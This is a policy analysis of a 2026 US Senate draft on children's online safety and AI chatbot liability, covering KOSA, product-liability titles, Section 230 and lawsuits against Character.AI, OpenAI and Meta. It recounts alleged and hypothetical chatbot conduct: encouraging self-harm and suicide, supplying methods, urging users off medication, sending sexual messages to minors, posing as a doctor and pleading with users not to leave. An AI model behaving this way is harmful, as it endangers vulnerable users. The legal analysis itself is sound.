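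The largest platforms would also have to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit. It would include the number of users known to be minors, the average and median time they spend on the platform, the reports of harm received, and an evaluation of how well the safeguards work. Auditors would have to consult parents and young people and consider signs of users' ages beyond what users state.

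The audit rule applies only to platforms with more than 10 million monthly US users that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. A messaging app with 50 million users might therefore be exempt, although strangers can reach children through private messages at least as easily as through public posts.

### Feeds without personal data

If a platform ranks content using data that users did not supply for that purpose, Title IV would require it to offer an alternative feed. Users of every age could switch to that feed easily, and the platform could not charge them more or refuse them service for switching.

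The alternative feed could still use the accounts a person follows, her search terms, her saved preferences and her current location, but not her browsing history, past locations, purchases or the platform's guesses about her. For example, it could show a football fan posts from the teams she follows, but it could not use the injury videos she had watched to select more of them.

Unlike the safeguards for minors, this right does not depend on the platform knowing anyone's age. Its weakness is that adults would have to choose it. Many people never change a default setting, so most would probably keep the personalized feed.

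### Whether KOSA reaches chatbots

KOSA would probably not apply to a standalone assistant such as ChatGPT. A covered platform must be an online platform, an online video game, a messaging application or a video streaming service, and an assistant does not fit well into any of these groups.

To count as an online platform, a service must "predominantly" provide a community forum for user-generated content. An AI assistant's user exchanges messages with a company's software, usually without meeting any other user. A button for sharing conversations would not make the assistant mainly a forum.

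A court would probably not treat a chatbot as a messaging application, because the term ordinarily refers to messages between people. But the draft does not define the term, so a lawyer could argue that it covers chatbots because people exchange messages with them. Some companion apps are more likely to fall under the video game category, which includes games that connect to the internet and sell in-game items. An app in which users earned points with a virtual girlfriend and bought clothes for her might qualify if a court accepted that it was a game.

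An app where users create and share chatbot characters is a closer case. Users might write a character's personality, add a picture and publish it for others to talk to and comment on. The FTC could argue that the whole catalog is user-generated content and that the app is a forum for sharing it. The company could answer that users spend nearly all their time in private conversations, where its own model writes the replies. The draft does not specify whether to measure "predominantly" by time, by features or in some other way. A company that wanted to stay outside KOSA could remove the comments and make the catalog less prominent.

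KOSA would apply more clearly to an AI companion built into a social network's app, because the network is already a covered platform and the companion would be one of its components. The law might not cover the same companion in a separate app.

Even for a covered app, the duty of care covers only features that increase use. If a character messages a user at midnight to ask where they have gone, that message is a notification and therefore a design feature. A character that pleads with users not to leave might also count, since the definition includes any component that encourages minors to spend more time on the app. But the duty would be hard to apply to a single answer recommending a dangerous diet if that answer did nothing to keep the user online.

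These gaps explain why the draft needs separate chatbot titles. Title I covers harm from a chatbot's design, development or operation, whether or not the chatbot keeps people online, and Title V would bar minors from AI companions. The House also combined KOSA with a separate chatbot bill, the SAFE BOTS Act, in its KIDS Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026).

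The first version of KOSA, S. 3663, covered commercial software applications that minors were likely to use. That definition would apparently have included ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nine months after the senators introduced the bill. A summary of a later version from Senator Blackburn's office instead lists particular kinds of service, including social networks, video games and messaging applications. The narrower definition excluded many ordinary apps and websites, but it also excluded AI assistants, which millions of teenagers would soon be using.

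### Differences from the 2025 Senate bill

Title IV keeps the duty of care, the seven harms, the safeguards and the deadlines of S. 1748. Blackburn's office mostly changed section numbers and cross-references, and at least one of the cross-references does not work.

Section 411 defines "geolocation" by referring to a definition in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 law on collecting data from children under 13. It describes that definition as "added by section 431(a)" of the draft, but section 431 contains the definitions for the rules on algorithms. It has no subsection (a) and adds nothing to the 1998 law. S. 1748 has the same error in a reference to its own section 201(a).

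The mistaken reference probably comes from the 2024 package, which combined KOSA with amendments to the privacy law. When the sponsors separated the two bills, they seem to have kept the reference, and Blackburn's office then updated its number. As a result, the safeguard restricting the sharing of a minor's location has no working definition of location. A court could use the ordinary meaning, but companies would not know whether sharing a user's city counted. The rules on algorithms distinguish precise from approximate location, with a boundary at five miles, but those definitions apply only to that part of the title.

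Another difference is who can break the rules on algorithms. The U.S. Senate's *KOSA 2025* (2025), a copy of the bill from before its introduction, refers to violations by "an operator of an online platform". The draft refers to violations by "an online platform", which it defines as a website, service or app. Read literally, the draft makes the website itself the offender, though a court would almost certainly apply the rule to the company that runs it.

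S. 1748 would displace only state laws that conflict with "this Act". Title IV replaces "this Act" with "this title", so the clause does not cover state laws that conflict with other parts of the draft. Blackburn's office also dropped KOSA's severability clause, since the draft has a general one. Both texts miscite the children's privacy law, using the section number of a law on student records. None of these edits changes the policy, so arguments about the 2025 bill's duty of care also apply to Title IV.

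### Whether a duty about design regulates speech

Critics' main objection to KOSA is that its duty of care would regulate content indirectly, because a platform's design cannot be separated from the speech it delivers. If endless scrolling through videos about extreme dieting causes eating disorders, the harm depends on what the videos show, since endless scrolling through cat videos does not cause them. The obvious way for a platform to reduce that harm is to show fewer videos about extreme dieting.

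EFF has argued that successive versions of the bill would let the government control which speech people can share and see. The ACLU says both the House and Senate versions would violate the First Amendment. Both groups and Fight for the Future argued that officials could still suppress LGBTQ content by targeting any feature that makes it available. For example, an official might claim that a recommendation system causes anxiety by showing teenagers videos about gender identity.

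The sponsors reply that the duty would not require a platform to remove any posts. A spokesperson for Blackburn said that KOSA was not intended to censor LGBT information. The text partly supports this position, because minors could still search for whatever they wanted and the government could not enforce the duty based on users' viewpoints. A platform could also reduce harm without judging posts, by stopping notifications at night, limiting how often the feed repeats a subject, or turning off personalized recommendations for minors.

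This reply is convincing for compulsive use. Badges and late notifications can make a teenager lose sleep whatever she is watching, and a company can change them without reviewing any videos. The link to compulsive use also narrows the category of depression and anxiety, so a case would fail if it claimed only that a video's message distressed a teenager.

The reply is weaker for eating disorders and suicidal behaviors, which need no connection to compulsive use. In *Blackburn, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act*, Blumenthal objected partly to what the algorithms showed, blaming "black box algorithms featuring eating disorders, bullying, suicidal thoughts, and more".

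The viewpoint clause doesn't fully solve this problem. A law can be neutral between opinions and still single out a subject, such as weight loss, and courts treat that as regulating content too. The clause could also weaken the cases the sponsors care about most. A video that praises extreme thinness expresses a viewpoint, and much of that speech is lawful. To avoid relying on the viewpoint, the FTC might have to argue that the platform showed a girl too many videos about weight in general, including those that warned against dieting.

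The clause also does not stop a platform from being overcautious. A company unsure what the FTC would consider reasonable could stop recommending anything about sexuality or mental health to minors. A teenager could still find a support group by searching, but only if she already knew what to look for. The exception for resources would protect a page on suicide prevention, but perhaps not another teenager's account of coming out.

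Courts have not settled the question. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that courts have found that some limits on design features do not restrict speech. The government usually needs only a rational reason for such limits. If a rule restricts speech but ignores its content, courts tend to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A rule aimed at particular content can face strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass. A limit on night-time notifications would probably face one of the two easier tests. A case about videos on dieting could face strict scrutiny, especially as the Supreme Court has recognized that platforms may be exercising their own free speech rights when they choose and order what users see.

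The sponsors have some support from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), where the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. But that law concerned sexual material that is legally obscene for minors. Most posts about dieting, sadness or sexuality are lawful for minors to read, and in cases that don't involve obscenity, some courts have applied strict scrutiny and struck down limits on minors' access to online platforms.

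The list of covered services could also face legal challenges. Title IV applies to forums for user-generated content but exempts many news and sports sites, and it lets streaming services that choose their own programs meet a shorter list of requirements. The Congressional Research Service noted that commentators expect challenges to the definitions in both the House and Senate bills, because similar definitions in state laws have led to litigation.

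Removing the duty of care would not end the dispute. The KIDS Act has no duty of care, but NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called it unconstitutional on the day the House passed it and predicted that courts would treat it as they had treated similar laws.

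## Liability of chatbot developers for harm

The Kids Online Safety Act would probably not cover a standalone chatbot, but the chatbot's developer could still face legal action over harm, from officials under Title I or from injured users and bereaved families under Title VII, the AI LEAD Act. Families have already sued chatbot companies under existing law, but the best-known cases have settled or still await a ruling on the central questions.

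### Reasonable care under Title I

Section 101 of the U.S. Senate draft makes a developer's duty of reasonable care depend on whether the developer could foresee the harm and whether the chatbot contributed to it.

If a companion app repeatedly encouraged a 40-year-old man to stop taking his medication until he ended up in the hospital, Title I would protect him as much as it would a teenager. If the company had records of the app giving other users the same advice, it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But if the man had stopped taking his medication before he installed the app, the chatbot might not have contributed to the harm.

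KOSA lists seven kinds of harm, but Title I does not define the term. A user who lost his savings on a chatbot's stock tip might count as harmed. The open wording could cover dangers nobody has foreseen, but it gives developers little idea of which ones to guard against first.

The duty also covers only harm to users. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Title I would not protect the people a user shot. Title VII might, because it would let anyone harmed by an AI system sue, but the parties could still dispute what OpenAI could have known.

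Two details of the wording could narrow the duty further. The chatbot's "design, development, and operation" must have been contributing factors, so a developer might argue that all three must have played a part. The conditions are also in the past tense, which suggests that the FTC would have to wait until a user had suffered harm. A court could reject both readings because the duty is meant to prevent harm.

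The FTC's rules on minimum safeguards could turn "reasonable care" into specific steps, such as testing a chatbot with simulated teenagers before release. The draft does not specify what the rules should cover or whether a developer that followed all of them would have met its duty, though the word "minimum" suggests that it might not have.

Blackburn proposed regular risk assessments in December 2025 but later dropped them. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, they would have covered how a platform's algorithms, engagement mechanics and data practices contributed to psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms. A company that never looked for problems could still be liable for a harm it should have foreseen, but without written assessments, investigators and families would have less evidence of what it knew. The FTC could perhaps restore the assessments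 by making them one of the minimum safeguards.

### The four claims in Title VII

Title VII covers all AI systems, not only chatbots, and defines each one as a "covered product". Its definition of harm includes death, physical injury, illness, emotional distress, damage to property, and financial or reputational injury. It also includes "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, which could apply to a child whom a chatbot had turned against her parents.

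A claimant could rely on any of four claims against a developer.

| Claim | What the claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Defective design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk |
| Failure to warn | The developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen |
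| Broken warranty | The developer made a factual statement or promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it |
| Strict liability | The product was in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse |

In each case, the claimant would also have to prove that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. This is probably harder than proving a contribution to the harm, as Title I requires, so the FTC might win a case that a family would lose.

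The design claim would often depend on whether the developer could have built a safer product. If a chatbot kept up a romantic role-play after a boy mentioned suicide, his family might propose a version that dropped the character and directed him to a crisis line. The developer might answer that this version would also interrupt users who were writing fiction or worried about a friend. The family would not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific one, but only if the harm was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That would be hard to show for a suicide, which can have many causes.

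A warranty claim would be simpler. If a company advertised its app as safe for teenagers and the app then sent a 13-year-old sexual messages, her family would not have to show that the company had been careless.

Strict liability for a "defective condition" would also apply even if the developer had taken "all possible care". The draft doesn't define "defective condition", and it requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design only when they claim the developer was careless. A family that could not describe a better chatbot might therefore plead strict liability instead. If courts allowed this, the alternative-design test would protect developers much less than it seems to.

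### Rules that matter for children

The presumption that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18 would matter in failure-to-warn claims, because developers generally do not have to warn people about obvious dangers. An adult who used a chatbot as a therapist might lose such a claim because the court considered the risk obvious. If the user were under 18, the developer would have to show that the risk was obvious.

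Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a suit brought by the child, the four years would not start before the child's eighteenth birthday. That delay applies only to the child's own suit, so parents who sued over their own loss after a child's death would get no extra time. However, their four years might not begin until they found the conversations on the child's phone.

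Under the draft, a developer or deployer could not use its terms of service to waive a right, unreasonably limit liability, or forbid a forum or procedure, and courts would not enforce a clause that did so. This would probably invalidate clauses that require users to go to private arbitration instead of court. Companies would probably contest this, because the draft does not mention arbitration and a separate federal law favors it.

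Title VII could also give families an indirect way to enforce Title V, which only public officials can enforce directly. If a product violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, Title VII would treat it as defective with respect to the risks that the rule aims to reduce. A company that let a 14-year-old use an AI companion without an age check might then be unable to deny that its product was defective. The child's family would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm.

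This route depends on whether Title V counts as a product safety statute, a term the draft does not define. Another difficulty is that the clause applies when the *product* does not comply, while Title V requires the company to check ages. The notice requirement fits the clause better because Title V requires the chatbot itself to disclose that it is not human. But a missing notice would be a less convincing cause of a serious injury than a missing age check.

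The same clause would apply to the FTC's minimum safeguards, because they would be regulations. If the FTC required chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line and a chatbot failed to do so, a family could use that breach in its own lawsuit, even though Title I gives families no right to sue.

### Businesses that use someone else's system

Many businesses offer chatbots they did not build. Title VII calls a person or business that uses or operates an AI system a deployer. A tutoring company that licensed a chatbot and used it as the developer intended would usually not be liable. It would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the system, or if it made a "substantial modification", such as turning the tutor into a flirtatious companion in a way the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated.

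If the developer is insolvent or a court cannot reach it, the deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer, even if the deployer had changed nothing. The deployer could seek repayment from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth little. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which should make them less likely to be out of a court's reach.

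Insolvency is a realistic problem for chatbot developers. Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbot characters, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that the company said it would keep operating while it looked for a buyer, and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to Character.AI's intellectual property.

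The rule on deployers would do little for a family with a claim against a company like Character.AI, which both built and ran its app. The definition of a deployer includes anyone who operates an AI system for others to use, so a lawyer could argue that a teenager who published a character was a deployer and should be liable in place of the bankrupt developer. The draft provides only that a deployer "may" be liable when the developer is bankrupt, and a judge would very likely refuse to hold the teenager liable.

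### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230 protects services from claims over information that someone else provided. It does not mention generative AI, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers what a chatbot writes.

The argument against protecting chatbot developers under Section 230 is that their own software, rather than someone else, composes the reply. The law counts a company as a provider of content if it is responsible for creating or developing it even "in part". The counterargument is that a chatbot builds its answers from text other people wrote, in response to what a user typed, somewhat as a search engine shows an excerpt from a website.

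The case against protection is more convincing when a chatbot gives a teenager original advice about her own life, since no website contains that conversation. Protection is more plausible when the chatbot quotes a web page word for word. Characters that users create fall in between, because another user may have written the character's personality, but the company's model generates the character's messages to a child.

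If Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's own replies, its repeal under Title III would matter much more to social networks than to chatbot companies. If Section 230 does cover them, a developer could try to use it as a defense against the new federal claims during the roughly 18 months between Title VII taking effect and the repeal. Title VII has no clause to prevent this.

### Garcia, Raine and later lawsuits

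The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that long, intimate conversations with chatbots led to his suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). According to the law firm Anderson Kill, families suing Character.AI also accused Google of funding the app and supplying its computing infrastructure despite knowing the risks.

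In May 2025 the federal court in Florida allowed Garcia's claims over defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes as unresolved whether the chatbot was a "product" after that ruling. The judge, Anne Conway, did treat the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the characters' output was speech.

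Both points matter because product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often refused to treat the ideas in a book or game as a defective product. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, the First Amendment may also limit when a company has to pay for the harm they cause. Conway's ruling let the case continue but did not resolve either question for other courts. The parties settled before she decided the merits.

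*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's *Raine v OpenAI AI Product Liability Lawsuit*, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. MLex's *OpenAI* lists their claims as strict liability and negligence over design and warnings, wrongful death, and violation of California's unfair competition law. They argue in part that a design meant to keep users engaged conflicted with OpenAI's safety protocols, and that ChatGPT failed to disengage. According to Mondaq, the court has not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death.

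In February 2026 a California court coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination puts related lawsuits from different counties before one judge but does not decide who is right. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) shows that the counties in this instance include San Francisco and Los Angeles.

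Most of the people in these cases were adults. Only two of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' request for coordination involved minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Three of the five people who died were adults aged 23 to 48. A law that protected only children would not have covered most of these cases, which is an argument for the broader reach of Titles I and VII.

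The group of cases is likely to grow. In October 2026 the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot, unprompted, led him into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. The family's lawyers expect the case to join the coordinated group. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

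### What the draft would have changed

Title VII has no clause applying it to past harm, and courts usually presume that a new liability covers only later events. Passing the draft now would therefore probably not help the Raines or the Habibs, but their cases show where it would help a similar family in the future.

The clearest change is that Title VII would define every AI system as a product. Garcia's lawyers had to persuade a judge that a chatbot app could be one, whereas a family suing under Title VII could go straight to arguing about the design and the warnings. A statute cannot override the First Amendment, however, so OpenAI or another developer could still argue that a damages award punished it for what its chatbot said.

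That argument might be weaker in a case about a design that kept a boy talking for hours than in one about a single answer. But design and content are hard to separate, for the same reason as in the dispute over KOSA. A family that proposes an alternative design that would have refused to discuss suicide methods is asking for the chatbot to say something different.

The draft might be less favorable to plaintiffs on design claims than the law the Raines are using. They argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That test does not depend on whether the developer had a reasonable alternative. Because the draft preserves general state law, including common law, a future family in California could probably still use that test alongside Title VII. The federal claim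 would be more useful in a state whose courts did not treat software as a product.

Title V would have affected the two best-known cases differently. Character.AI offered companions, so it would have had to check Sewell Setzer's age and keep him out, and failing to do so might have supported a damages claim. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general assistant. Unless ChatGPT counted as a companion, Title V would have let him keep using it after an age check, and his parents would have had to base their claim on other failures.

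Title VII would have added little to Garcia's claim against Google. It covers those who design, code, produce, own, modify, use or operate an AI system, but does not list those who supply money or computing power to another company. Garcia would still have needed state law to pursue that claim.

### Small developers

Title I applies to "each developer" of a chatbot, whatever its size. Opponents of open-ended duties argue that this favors large companies. OpenAI can hire lawyers and safety testers and fund years of litigation, but a firm with five employees may not learn what reasonable care means until a court rules that it fell short. Some firms would leave the market or never enter it, and children might have fewer good educational tools. Title VII adds to the risk because it does not cap damages and lets successful claimants seek their legal fees.

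Character.AI's bankruptcy is only partial evidence for this view. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its announcement, but Law360 reports that it also cited high development costs. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, so it was not a typical small firm.

Defenders can reply that negligence law already applies to small businesses. A toy maker with five employees must take reasonable care, and a court can consider what the firm could have foreseen and done when deciding what was reasonable. The Raines' lawsuit shows that chatbot developers already face uncertain claims under state law without the draft. Many small firms would also be deployers of a larger company's model, and Title VII would usually protect them if they used it as intended.

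This reply works better for Title I than for strict liability, where being careful is no defense. It is also weaker for small developers that release models for others to download and alter. If someone removes a model's safeguards, the original developer escapes strict liability only if the change was a substantial modification that alone caused the harm. Since people often remove safeguards from downloadable models, a court might find that the developer should have anticipated the change, which would then not count as a substantial modification.

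The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's safeguards and does not protect developers that follow them. Under Title VII, a court could find a chatbot defective even if it complied with every safety rule. Blackburn could reduce this uncertainty by adding a deadline and protecting developers that comply.

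## What state attorneys general could do

Under the draft, a state attorney general could sue a chatbot developer for failing to take reasonable care and recover money for the residents harmed, but could not sue a social media platform for breaching the similar duty in KOSA. Four of the five titles give states a role, with different powers in each.

| Title | What a state could enforce | Court | What it could obtain |
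|---|---|---|---|
| I (duty of care) | The whole duty | State or federal | Court orders, damages, restitution, other relief |
| IV (KOSA) | Sections 413 to 415, on safeguards, parental tools, notices and audits | State or federal | Court orders, damages, restitution, other relief |
| V (GUARD Act) | Rules on accounts, age checks, notices and companions | State or federal | Court orders only |
| VII (AI LEAD Act) | Liability for harm from AI systems, and limits on terms of service | Federal | Court orders, damages, restitution, legal fees, other relief |

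Title III gives states no new grounds to sue, but repealing Section 230 would remove a defense that companies use against both states and private plaintiffs.

None of the four titles expressly lets a state collect civil penalties, which a company pays to the government whether or not anyone proves a loss. Titles V and VII give that power to the US Attorney General. Titles I and IV let a state ask for whatever other relief a court considers appropriate, but a court probably would not read such a general phrase as permission to impose penalties. This gap matters because penalties under state law account for some of the largest sums states have won from technology companies.

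### The two duties of care

Only the FTC can enforce KOSA's duty of care. Some state consumer laws, however, let an attorney general treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. California, for example, might have sued a platform under its Unfair Competition Law, citing a breach of KOSA's duty as the unlawful act. Section 419(b)(6) prevents this by barring state attorneys general from using a breach of the duty as the basis of liability in suits under state law.

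The clause would not protect a platform's design from every state lawsuit. An attorney general who thought daily viewing badges harmed teenagers could still argue that the badges were unfair in themselves, or that the company had lied about their effects. The company would probably reply that this was in substance a KOSA claim, and courts would have to decide how much state claims could overlap with KOSA.

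States could also sue over some design features under section 413, for example if a company left autoplay on for 14-year-olds using its video app. But a state would have to prove that the company knew these users were minors, and it could not argue that the company should have done more than section 413 specifies.

Title I has none of these restrictions. A state could enforce the entire duty against a chatbot developer, and the title would not stop it from using a breach in a case under state law. Title I also lacks KOSA's rule against enforcement based on users' viewpoints, and it does not define harm. An attorney general who disliked a chatbot's answers to teenagers about gender identity could claim that the answers caused distress. The First Amendment would still limit such a case, but KOSA's sponsors added further protections.

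One could defend the difference by arguing that suing a chatbot's developer threatens less of what users themselves say, because a platform mostly carries other people's speech while the developer is responsible for software that composes its own replies. That is a reasonable argument for letting states enforce Title I, but not for leaving out a viewpoint clause altogether. Teenagers also use chatbots to find information, and a developer worried about 50 attorneys general could program its chatbot to avoid contested subjects.

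### A drafting error in Title I

Title I imposes its duty on chatbot developers, but its clause on state lawsuits applies when a "covered platform" has violated the title. Neither Title I nor the draft's opening definitions define that term. KOSA defines it, but only for its own part of Title IV.

The rest of the clause matches KOSA's almost word for word, so Blackburn's office probably copied it and forgot to change "covered platform" to "developer". A court would most likely read the term as "developer" anyway, because only developers owe the duty and the clause would otherwise have no effect.

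A developer's lawyers could argue that the court should borrow KOSA's definition instead. Under that definition, a state could sue Meta over a chatbot inside Instagram, but probably not the maker of a standalone companion app. This reading would exempt many of the companies that Title I seems meant to cover, so a court would have good reason to reject it, but the argument could still delay the first state case by months. Blackburn could prevent it by changing two words in the draft.

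### Notice to the FTC and parallel suits

Both KOSA and Title I require a state to notify the FTC before suing, but neither imposes a waiting period. The state could send the FTC its complaint and file it in court the same day. If the attorney general decided that advance notice was not feasible, the state could notify the FTC when it filed.

The FTC could then intervene (join the case without taking it over). It could move the case from state to federal court, argue any point that arose, and appeal. If a Kentucky state judge seemed likely to adopt an unusual reading of "reasonable care", the FTC could ask a federal judge to decide the question instead.

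The bar on new state cases while an FTC case is pending also applies under both titles. It would not end a case that a state had already filed, so states would have a reason to file quickly. The FTC could sue after a state gave notice but before it filed, and the state would then be barred from filing.

The bar would not stop a state from suing the same company under Title V, Title VII or its own consumer law, and none of those suits requires notice to the FTC. Without an FTC case, every state could sue the same developer over the same chatbot, each on behalf of its own residents.

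### A 15-year-old and a companion app

Suppose a 15-year-old in Ohio spends several weeks talking to a character in a standalone companion app. The character encourages her to cut herself, and she ends up in the hospital. The company never checked her age, and its records include similar conversations with other users.

Under Title I, Ohio could sue the developer in state or federal court after notifying the FTC. The state would use the company's records to argue that the harm was foreseeable, and the conversations to argue that the chatbot contributed to it. It could ask for changes to the app and for compensation for the girl and other residents. Ohio law would determine how the state distributed the money, so the draft does not guarantee her a particular share.

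KOSA would probably give Ohio no grounds to sue, because a standalone companion app is unlikely to be a covered platform. If the companion were part of a social network that knew the girl was a minor, Ohio could sue the network for lacking parental tools or for ignoring a report from her mother. But Ohio could not use KOSA to sue over a companion design that encouraged her to harm herself, because that claim would fall under the duty of care, which only the FTC could enforce.

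Title V fits the facts well but offers a weaker remedy. Ohio could ask a court to order the company to check ages and keep minors from using the companion. It could sue before any child had been hurt, because the title lets a state act when a violation threatens its residents' interests. Ohio could not obtain money, and only federal officials could pursue penalties or criminal charges.

Title VII would let Ohio seek damages again, in federal court and under a stricter test of causation. A developer is liable for harm "to the claimant", and the title defines the claimant as whoever brings the lawsuit. Read literally, this would require Ohio to show that the app had harmed Ohio itself. But another section lets attorneys general obtain damages "on behalf of individuals". That phrase would mean little if they could recover only their own losses, so a court would probably accept proof that the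 app had harmed the girl. Her family could also sue under Title VII. The draft has no rule for coordinating the two cases, though courts generally do not let a person collect twice for the same loss.

Ohio could combine all these claims in federal court. If it preferred Ohio state court, it would probably have to leave out Title VII, and the company could still usually move the case to federal court if it relied on other federal law. A state that wanted a local judge and jury might therefore sue only under its own consumer law, as several states have already done.

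### Action against chatbot companies

Attorneys general have tried to influence chatbot companies through joint letters as well as lawsuits. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 42 wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, urging stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or produce delusional answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 36 had written to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

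Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, brought the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot on 8 January 2026. He sued Character.AI in state court, alleging that the app preyed on children who could not tell real friends from artificial ones. He relied on Kentucky's consumer protection and data protection laws, according to the Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that Kentucky faults the company for lacking age gates, parental consent and identity checks, which are close to what Title V would require.

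Legal Reader reported that Kentucky asked for a court order and penalties of at least $2,000 per violation. Character.AI replied that it had gone much further than the law required by ending open-ended chats for U.S. users under 18.

In May, Pennsylvania sued the same company over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes the claim as unlicensed medical practice, and the state asked for an immediate order to stop it. The case is not specifically about children, but Title V would prohibit such conduct nationwide. Pennsylvania is challenging it under rules that legislators wrote for human doctors.

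Character.AI's bankruptcy then gave the states another way to influence the company. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking the bankruptcy court for protections in any sale. Several of their states had been investigating the company since the Garcia family's lawsuit and had identified possible violations of consumer and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general pointed out that the company had limited minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse the change. Title V's ban would address that problem because it would bind whoever ran the app.

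The sale also involved users' conversations. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), written for the Oregon Department of Justice, reports that Oregon's attorney general obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed transfer of chats and personal data. On 24 November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the company's plan to auction the private chats from more than 21 million US accounts on 1 December. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that users had registered more than 2.1 million of those accounts as belonging to minors. Title V's data rules would not have covered these chats, because those rules protect only the information a company collects to verify age.

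### Verdicts and settlements against Meta

The states' largest results so far concern social media. On 24 March 2026, six days after Blackburn released her draft, a Santa Fe jury found Meta liable for harming children and misleading consumers about its platforms' safety. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued under the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026).

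The jury set civil penalties of $375 million by applying the maximum of $5,000 to each of two kinds of violation for 37,500 users. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reported that the state had asked for more than $2 billion by counting all 207,800 monthly teenage users it attributed to Meta in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal. Fortune (2026) put the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the penalty equaled about 16 hours of revenue.

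In August a judge added an order that may affect Meta more. He required the company to pay $567 million for a youth mental health program, under the state's claim that the platforms were a public nuisance (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). He also compared the platforms to factories and ordered new safeguards for children, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026) reported that Torrez still wanted Congress and state lawmakers to act.

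New Mexico would have had a harder case under the draft. The jury there imposed penalties without calculating each teenager's losses. KOSA would not have let the state seek penalties. It would have let the state seek damages for missing safeguards, but not for a breach of the duty of care.

In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn (2026) cites the New Mexico verdict and one in California as evidence of momentum for her bill. The California verdict came in a private lawsuit, so only the New Mexico case shows what a state can do.

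A much larger group of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use and had illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial of 29 states' claims began in a federal court in California on 18 August 2026. At a pretrial hearing, the judge called the states' $1.4 trillion penalty estimate "unreasonable" but said Meta's $4 million figure was "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*.

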